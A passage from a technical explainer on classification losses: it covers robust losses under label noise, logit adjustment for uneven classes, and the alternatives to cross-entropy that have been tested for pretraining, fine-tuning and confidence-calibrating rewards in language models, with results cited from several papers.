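The minimax version was the most accurate of the three on CIFAR-100 with noise, but the ordinary version did as well or slightly better on CIFAR-10. On noisy CIFAR-100, cross-entropy was by far the least accurate but had the best-calibrated probabilities. The minimax version also learned faster than the ordinary one with q fixed at about 0.7. All runs used the same learning rate, so its larger gradients may explain part of the difference in speed.

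### Noise in real labels

Mistakes in real labels are rarely uniform. People confuse similar classes and mislabel blurred or ambiguous images more often, so the noise depends on the input.

Ghosh and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for noise whose rate varies between inputs, provided the wrong labels are still spread evenly over the other classes. If some classifier in the model has zero clean risk, a symmetric loss still finds the right minimiser. Otherwise, let ρ be the lowest clean risk and ε_max the highest noise rate at any input. The clean risk after training on noisy labels is then at most

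ρ / (1 − Kε_max/(K − 1))

With ten classes and ρ = 0.05, this is 0.09 if ε_max is 40% and 0.45 if ε_max is 80%. For noise that depends on the class, their guarantee requires zero clean risk and requires the right label to be more common than any single wrong one. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) also lists "asymmetric" losses, which tolerate more general noise as long as correct labels outnumber wrong ones.

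No loss can correct some kinds of label noise. If most annotators call a certain kind of wolf a husky, the training data look exactly the same as if those animals were huskies. Only outside information, such as a few labels checked by an expert, can reveal the mistake.

Experiments with more realistic noise give mixed results. In Mohri and Zhong's test with mislabelled ambiguous images, the linear-core loss beat cross-entropy, but generalised cross-entropy barely did. Bondugula and colleagues trained on 50 classes of WebVision, a collection of web images with naturally occurring label errors. With q at about 0.7, the minimax version clearly beat ordinary generalised cross-entropy, which seemed to underfit. They did not tune q for this test, so a smaller value might have narrowed the gap.

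A developer with naturally noisy labels therefore can't count on the large gains found under uniform noise. Noisy validation labels are also less reliable here, because noise that depends on the input can change the ranking of classifiers. Checking a few hundred validation labels by hand may help more than changing the loss, because it allows a fair comparison of losses.

### Balanced error and logit adjustment

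Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A classifier that calls everyone healthy has an error rate of 1% but is useless. Balanced error averages the error rates within each class, which here gives (0% + 100%)/2 = 50%.

To minimise balanced error, a classifier should divide each class's probability for the input by π_k, the share of class k in the data, and pick the class with the largest result. In the example, it should predict the disease for any patient whose risk is above 1%. Under balanced error, then, one missed case counts as much as 99 false alarms. A developer who knows the real costs of each kind of error should use them to set the threshold instead, as the apple grower did in the first section.

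Logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds this rule into training. It adds log π_k to each score before computing cross-entropy, but uses the unadjusted scores for prediction. Cross-entropy is lowest when the adjusted scores give the true probabilities, and at that point each unadjusted score equals log(probability/π_k), up to a shared constant. For a patient with a 5% risk, the scores are log(0.05/0.01) = 1.61 for disease and log(0.95/0.99) = −0.04 for health, so the model predicts disease. Training on plain cross-entropy and subtracting log π_k afterwards would give the same result if the model learned the true probabilities.

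Some developers multiply the adjustment by a tunable number. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, prove that the loss is consistent for balanced error only if this number is 1. They also propose two families of losses based on generalised cross-entropy:

- The generalised logit-adjusted loss adds log π_k/(1 − q) to each score. The larger adjustment compensates for the overconfidence that generalised cross-entropy encourages.
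- The generalised class-aware loss divides each example's loss by the share of its class, and divides all the scores by a number that depends on the true class.

The logit-adjusted and class-aware losses both have H-consistency bounds for balanced error. With q = 0, the logit-adjusted bound grows in proportion to 1/π_min and the class-aware bound in proportion to 1/√π_min, where π_min is the share of the rarest class. If that class is 1% of the data, these factors are 100 and 10. Cortes and colleagues see this as an advantage of the class-aware loss, but the two losses weight examples differently, so an equal excess loss doesn't mean equally good training. The class-aware bound does cover some models with limited scores, for which logit adjustment can fail.

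The experiments tested the losses on image datasets in which the largest class had 100 times as many examples as the smallest. The table shows balanced error, averaged over five runs and converted from sums over the classes.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.2% | 61.5% |
| Class-weighted cross-entropy | 28.0% | 62.2% |
| Logit-adjusted | 22.3% | 56.2% |
| Generalised class-aware | 21.9% | 54.0% |
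| Generalised logit-adjusted | 20.7% | 53.7% |

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from ordinary logit adjustment, which has nothing to tune. Cortes and colleagues made the test sets as uneven as the training sets, which would leave the rarest CIFAR-10 class with about 10 test images and the rarest CIFAR-100 class with one. Small differences between the new losses therefore mean little. The problem is worse in their tests with a ratio of 1,000, where the class-aware loss did slightly better.

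### Why class weights wear off

Class-weighted cross-entropy is the oldest remedy for uneven classes. It multiplies each example's loss by a number that is larger for rarer classes. It also minimises balanced error when data is unlimited and the model is unrestricted, but it did slightly worse than plain cross-entropy in the table.

The margin theory described earlier explains this. Once a linear classifier fits every training example, further training on cross-entropy gradually cancels the effect of such weights. A deep network that fits its training data behaves similarly, so weights have little effect on the final classifier.

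Class weights change the order in which a network learns to distinguish classes. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With plain cross-entropy, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and common digits from rare ones by step 150, but could not tell the two rare digits apart until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

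To explain this, they analyse a simplified model with freely adjustable features and the square loss. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the model learns to tell common classes apart about √R times faster than rare ones, or ten times faster for R = 100. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make the speeds nearly equal. Training with or without these weights eventually reaches the same solution, so a developer who uses class weights should also stop early, when balanced error on validation data is lowest.

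By the same margin argument, ordinary logit adjustment should also lose its effect as training continues. Adding a constant to a score multiplies the exponential tail of cross-entropy by a constant, just as a class weight does. The class-aware loss instead divides the scores by a class-specific number, which changes how fast the tail falls, so it can move the final boundary. Cortes and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with a penalty on large weights, so their networks may not have been near the limit where this argument applies. The limit therefore does not explain why logit adjustment did so much better than class weights in their experiments.

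## Is cross-entropy the best loss for language models?

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. There are often 32,000 or more tokens, and some appear far more often than others. The model's input is the text so far. Given "The cat sat on the", the model assigns a probability to every token, and the true class is the token that comes next in the training text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model makes this prediction at every position in a huge collection of text, and developers nearly always use cross-entropy as the loss.

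The error rate matters less for language models than for models that classify photographs. A program generates text by repeatedly drawing a token at random from the model's probabilities and adding it to the text. The quality of the text therefore depends on the whole distribution, including plausible tokens that aren't the most likely, which strengthens the case for a strictly proper loss.

### The likelihood of a whole text

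A model's probability for a text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. If it gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the text has a probability of 1/64. With base-2 logarithms, the three cross-entropies are 1, 2 and 3 bits, which add up to 6 bits, or −log₂(1/64). The sum of the token losses is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, so minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation for texts as well as for tokens.

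The total cross-entropy loss on a text, measured in bits, is also about the size of the file the model can compress it to. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use a model's predictions to store a text in at most two bits more than −log₂ of its probability, and anyone with the same model can recover the text exactly. If the model's probabilities are the true ones, no other lossless method can save more than those two bits on average. Training on cross-entropy is therefore the same as training a model to compress its training text as far as possible. Developers can also divide the total bits by the number of characters to compare models that split text into different tokens.

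A model's total cross-entropy on a text depends only on the probability it gives the whole text, but its total Brier loss also depends on the probabilities it gives individual tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens and a text is two tokens long. One model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.25 and 1. Both give the text a probability of 0.25 and have a total cross-entropy of 2 bits, but the total Brier loss is 1 for the first model and 1.125 for the second.

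Applying the Brier loss to whole texts instead is infeasible, because it depends on the probability of every possible text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ texts of 100 tokens. Cross-entropy needs only the probability of the text that occurred. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the main reason language models use no other strictly proper loss.

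They solve this by applying the other loss to each token separately and adding up the results. The true distribution still minimizes the expected loss, because a model that gets every next-token distribution right also gets the probability of every text right. The likelihood argument therefore doesn't prove that cross-entropy leads to a better model. The choice between strictly proper losses still affects which mistakes a real model makes.

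### Brier and spherical losses

Shao and colleagues tested the Brier loss and the spherical loss, −p_y/‖p‖, where p_y is the probability the model gives the true token and ‖p‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. Both are strictly proper, but unlike cross-entropy they are bounded, so they penalise a model very little for ignoring rare tokens. In one example from the paper, one of 100 labels has a probability of 0.901 and each of the others has 0.001. A model that gives the first label a probability of 1 and the rest zero has an expected Brier loss 0.01 above the minimum. For the spherical loss the difference is less than 0.0001, and for cross-entropy it is infinite.

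Most tokens in a vocabulary are rare in most contexts, so this is a serious weakness for pretraining. A second problem is that the Brier and spherical losses give very small gradients early in training. When 32,000 tokens have equal probabilities, the gradient for the true token's score is almost 1 under cross-entropy, about 0.006 under the spherical loss and about 0.00006 under the Brier loss. Optimisers such as Adam can correct for gradients that are all small, but not for the Brier loss's bias towards tokens that already have a fairly high probability. When Shao and colleagues trained models from scratch, the Brier loss was the slowest of the three and gave the worst results.

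Shao and colleagues reported substantial improvements in translation and summarisation when they replaced cross-entropy with the other losses and changed no other settings. They also reported gains for LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. But these two models had already learned language through pretraining with cross-entropy. Pretraining them again would have cost too much, so Shao and colleagues used the other losses only to fine-tune them on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses.

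A later comparison was less favourable to the Brier loss. Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, trained three small models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used the Brier loss as one of several baselines. They scored the generated text with Mauve, which measures how closely the distribution of generated text matches that of human text; the best score is 1. They tested each model on four collections, and the Brier loss scored lower than cross-entropy in eight of the twelve comparisons, higher in two and the same in two. The largest gap was 0.80 against 0.67, for the 125-million-parameter model OPT-125M on a larger set of Wikipedia articles. Many of the other gaps were no larger than the standard error, which was up to 0.05. All the methods used the same learning rate.

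The Brier loss has done better in a different kind of language model. A flow-based model starts with a random vector at each position in the text and moves all the vectors step by step towards ones that represent tokens. At each step, it predicts a probability for every token at each position and moves the vector there towards the average of the token vectors, weighted by these probabilities. Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026), in *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, prove that the squared error in the probabilities, which is the Brier loss, limits the error in this movement. They continued training pretrained models with the Brier loss, cross-entropy or the squared error of the average vector. The Brier loss gave the best generative perplexity, which measures how predictable another language model finds the generated text. Bland or repetitive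 text can also score well on this measure, and the reason for using squared error applies only to models that average token vectors, so this result is weak evidence about models that predict one token after another.

### Reshaping cross-entropy during pretraining

Few researchers can afford to compare losses in pretraining. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, did so with models of 1 to 20 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. They multiplied the cross-entropy gradient at each position by

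p^(1 − (1 − p)^β)

where p is the probability of the true token. Setting β to zero gives ordinary cross-entropy. With β = −0.25, the multiplier is 1.14 at p = 0.5 and close to 1 when p is very small or very large, so the model learns a slightly sharper distribution than the true one. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.82 at p = 0.5 and the distribution becomes flatter. A separate variant left the true token's gradient alone and pushed down every token outside the model's 100 likeliest.

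All the versions reached similar perplexity on text. For the 1-billion-parameter model, neither setting beat cross-entropy, with average scores on 19 benchmarks of 31.4 for the sharper setting, 31.6 for cross-entropy and 31.1 for the flatter setting. Larger models benefited more from the sharper setting and from lowering the probability of unlikely tokens.

Wu and colleagues mainly studied how the models performed after further training. They gave three of the larger models another 100 billion tokens, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates solutions to mathematics problems and is trained to favour those with correct answers. The 4- and 10-billion-parameter models did better if pretraining had made their distributions sharper. A flatter distribution might be expected to help by producing more varied attempts, but the variety of the flatter models' output collapsed early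 in reinforcement learning.

This is the best evidence here that another loss can improve on cross-entropy in pretraining, but the improvement comes from a small change to the loss. Neither setting of β raises any token's gradient by more than about 14% or lowers it by more than about 19%.

### Fine-tuning on a familiar subject

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of prompts with model answers. Developers usually keep cross-entropy for this stage too. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared it with other members of the family

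(1 − p^α)/α

where p is the probability of the true token. This is generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed for wrong labels, with α in place of q and with values above 1 allowed. Li and colleagues mainly compared −log p with the case α = 1, which they write as −p because the constant in 1 − p has no effect on training.

The gradient for the true token's score has size p^α(1 − p), which is largest at p = α/(1 + α). For cross-entropy (α = 0), the gradient is largest on tokens that the model gave a probability near 0. For the loss −p (α = 1), it is largest on tokens with a probability of 0.5, and for the loss with α = 10, on tokens with a probability of about 0.91.

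The −p loss is the same as mean absolute error. Training a network from scratch with this loss is hard, but in fine-tuning it sometimes beats cross-entropy by a wide margin. Li and colleagues tested 8 models on 27 benchmarks in 7 subject areas. The table shows some of their main results. The third column is the average probability the model gave to the training answers' tokens before fine-tuning.

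| Subject | Model | Average probability | Score before | After −log p | After −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.80 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |
| Puzzles | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |

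In the puzzles, the model must read words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters, which it had probably never seen in pretraining. Li and colleagues conclude that the best loss depends on how much the model has already learned about the task.

Suppose a model has learned to solve a certain equation and gives 90% probability to continuing with "Therefore", but the training answer continues with "So", to which the model gave 2%. The cross-entropy gradient on the logit for "So" has magnitude 0.98, so training pushes hard to change a harmless word choice. With the loss −p, where p is the probability of the training token, the magnitude is only 0.02. A small gradient is even more useful if the unlikely token is a mistake in the training answer. But if the model gives the right token a low probability because it doesn't know the answer to an unfamiliar puzzle, −p mostly ignores what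 the model needs to learn. Label noise creates the same dilemma, because a label with low predicted probability may be wrong, or it may be correct and not yet learned.

An ablation supports this explanation. Li and colleagues trained on −log p but skipped every token with a probability below 0.2. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics score to 38.2, slightly higher than −p did. Most of the harm from cross-entropy therefore came from the unlikely tokens, and the shape of the loss elsewhere made little difference. When they varied α, mathematics accuracy rose until α was about 1 and then levelled off, while puzzle accuracy was highest at 0.1, the lowest value they tried.

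Other tasks followed the same pattern. On programming, training with −p raised the average score of a model specialised in code from 63.6 to 77.8, while cross-entropy raised it to 74.7. On questions in seven languages with little training text, such as Wolof and Nepali, LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 16.1 after training with cross-entropy and 11.5 after training with −p.

Two of the additional experiments are weaker evidence than they seem. In a test of general instruction-following, judges preferred the −p model's answers 41% of the time at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 57% at 14 billion. Li and colleagues say that only the size of the model changed, but the learning rate also fell from 0.00005 to 0.000001. In the other experiment, they added a small amount of label noise to a set of science questions with four possible answers each. Cross-entropy's accuracy fell from 95% to 27%, which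 is close to guessing, while −p kept 92%. A small amount of ordinary noise seems unlikely to explain that drop, because in Zhang and Sabuncu's experiment on images, cross-entropy kept an accuracy of 82% with 40% of the labels wrong.

### Sharper distributions and lost variety

The −p loss is improper, and a model minimises it by putting all its probability on the most likely token. If 60% of good solutions to a problem begin with algebra and 40% with a diagram, a model that fully minimised this loss would always begin with algebra.

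A model with a sharper output distribution can score higher on tests without having learned anything new. Suppose a solution is 200 tokens long and each random draw has a 0.5% chance of picking a token that ruins it. Then 37% of solutions contain no such token. If sharpening reduces the chance to 0.1%, that share rises to 82%. A developer can get a similar effect from a model trained on cross-entropy by lowering the sampling temperature, which concentrates the draws on the most likely tokens.

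Li and colleagues sampled the mathematics answers at a temperature of 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged, but generated the medical and puzzle answers at a temperature of 0, which always picks the most likely token. Sharpening the probabilities therefore had far more room to help on mathematics. Testing the cross-entropy models at several temperatures would show how much of the 14-point gain on mathematics required a new loss.

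Some evidence suggests that −p reduces variety. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on correct solutions to mathematics problems and drew 16 answers to each test question at a temperature of 1. The table gives the average accuracy and the share of questions with at least one right answer among the 16.

| Model | Average accuracy, −log p | Average accuracy, −p | At least one right, −log p | At least one right, −p |
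|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.5% | 30.7% | 57.5% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8% | 44.1% | 69.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 39.6% | 68.1% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.2% | 29.6% | 60.7% | 61.7% |

With −p, average accuracy was higher for all four models, but for two of them the share of questions solved at least once was about 7 points lower. We would expect this drop if those two models repeated the same few approaches. The other two show no clear loss of variety. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B already solved 62.8% of the questions at least once, so training on −p made its answers more reliable without extending the range of problems it could solve.

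This matters to developers who plan to use reinforcement learning afterwards, because it can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. Wu and colleagues found benefits from sharper pretraining, but their results don't remove the concern. They changed cross-entropy only slightly, and the change did not reduce the share of mathematics and programming problems that the models could solve in up to 64 attempts.

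Calibration is a further risk, since the well-calibrated language models in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments were trained with cross-entropy alone. Li and colleagues and Yu and colleagues measured how often answers were right, so their experiments don't show how overconfident their models become in practice.

### Long reasoning

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers often teach this to a smaller model by distillation, which means fine-tuning it on reasoning written by a stronger model. Yu and colleagues compared the two losses on three sets of worked solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. The longest solutions include false starts and corrections, with words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Each cell gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, first with −log p and then with −p.

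| Model | Short solutions | Medium solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8 / 37.4 | 42.8 / 44.1 | 45.6 / 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.3 / 43.0 | 47.5 / 48.4 | 56.1 / 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 / 33.9 | 39.2 / 39.6 | 46.4 / 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3 / 21.8 | 29.2 / 29.6 | 30.3 / 23.3 |

−p scored 8 to 15 points higher than cross-entropy on short solutions, in line with Li and colleagues' results, but 5 to 29 points lower on long ones. All the solutions were in mathematics, so a model's familiarity with the subject is not enough to make −p the better choice. The model must also assign a high probability to the training text itself, and a model trained mostly on tidy textbook solutions may give a low probability to "wait" in the middle of a calculation.

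Yu and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that unlikely tokens are mostly noise in short solutions, while in long ones many of them mark a change of direction that the model has to learn. The lengths of the models' answers only partly fit this explanation. After training on long solutions with −p, Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 29,000 tokens per answer, compared with 14,000 after cross-entropy, which suggests that it had not learned when to stop. Qwen3-4B wrote 6,000 tokens instead of 12,000, as if it had not learned to reason at length. Both results could come from giving too little weight to unlikely tokens during training.

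The three sets differed in more than length. The short solutions came from a public collection, while a Qwen3 model generated the other two sets, and the models trained for one pass on the short set but three on the others. Yu and colleagues did not tune the learning rate separately for each loss. A higher rate might have helped −p on the long solutions, but it would not have restored the balance between likely and unlikely tokens.

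Every model in the table scored highest when trained with cross-entropy on long solutions, so that combination is the best option for a developer who can choose the training data. The case for −p, or for skipping unlikely tokens, is strongest when only short solutions are available and the model already gives them high probabilities. The developer can check those probabilities before training.

### Scoring rules as rewards

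Reinforcement learning usually gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence c between 0 and 1 after its answer, and changed the reward to

correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The second term is a Brier loss on the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

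Cross-entropy would not work in place of the Brier term because it could reward a deliberately wrong answer more than a real attempt. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would earn 0. Giving the cross-entropy term less weight would limit the problem to harder questions, not remove it. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper losses avoid the problem if their weight is small enough, so the boundedness that makes the Brier loss weak on rare tokens is an advantage here.

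Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA. Answering them requires combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which are missing. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
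| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. Training a second model to judge the first one's answers reduced the error almost as much, to 0.07, but it requires running two large models. On the six unfamiliar datasets, the Brier term still left an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy, so the stated confidence is unreliable outside the kind of question the model trained on.
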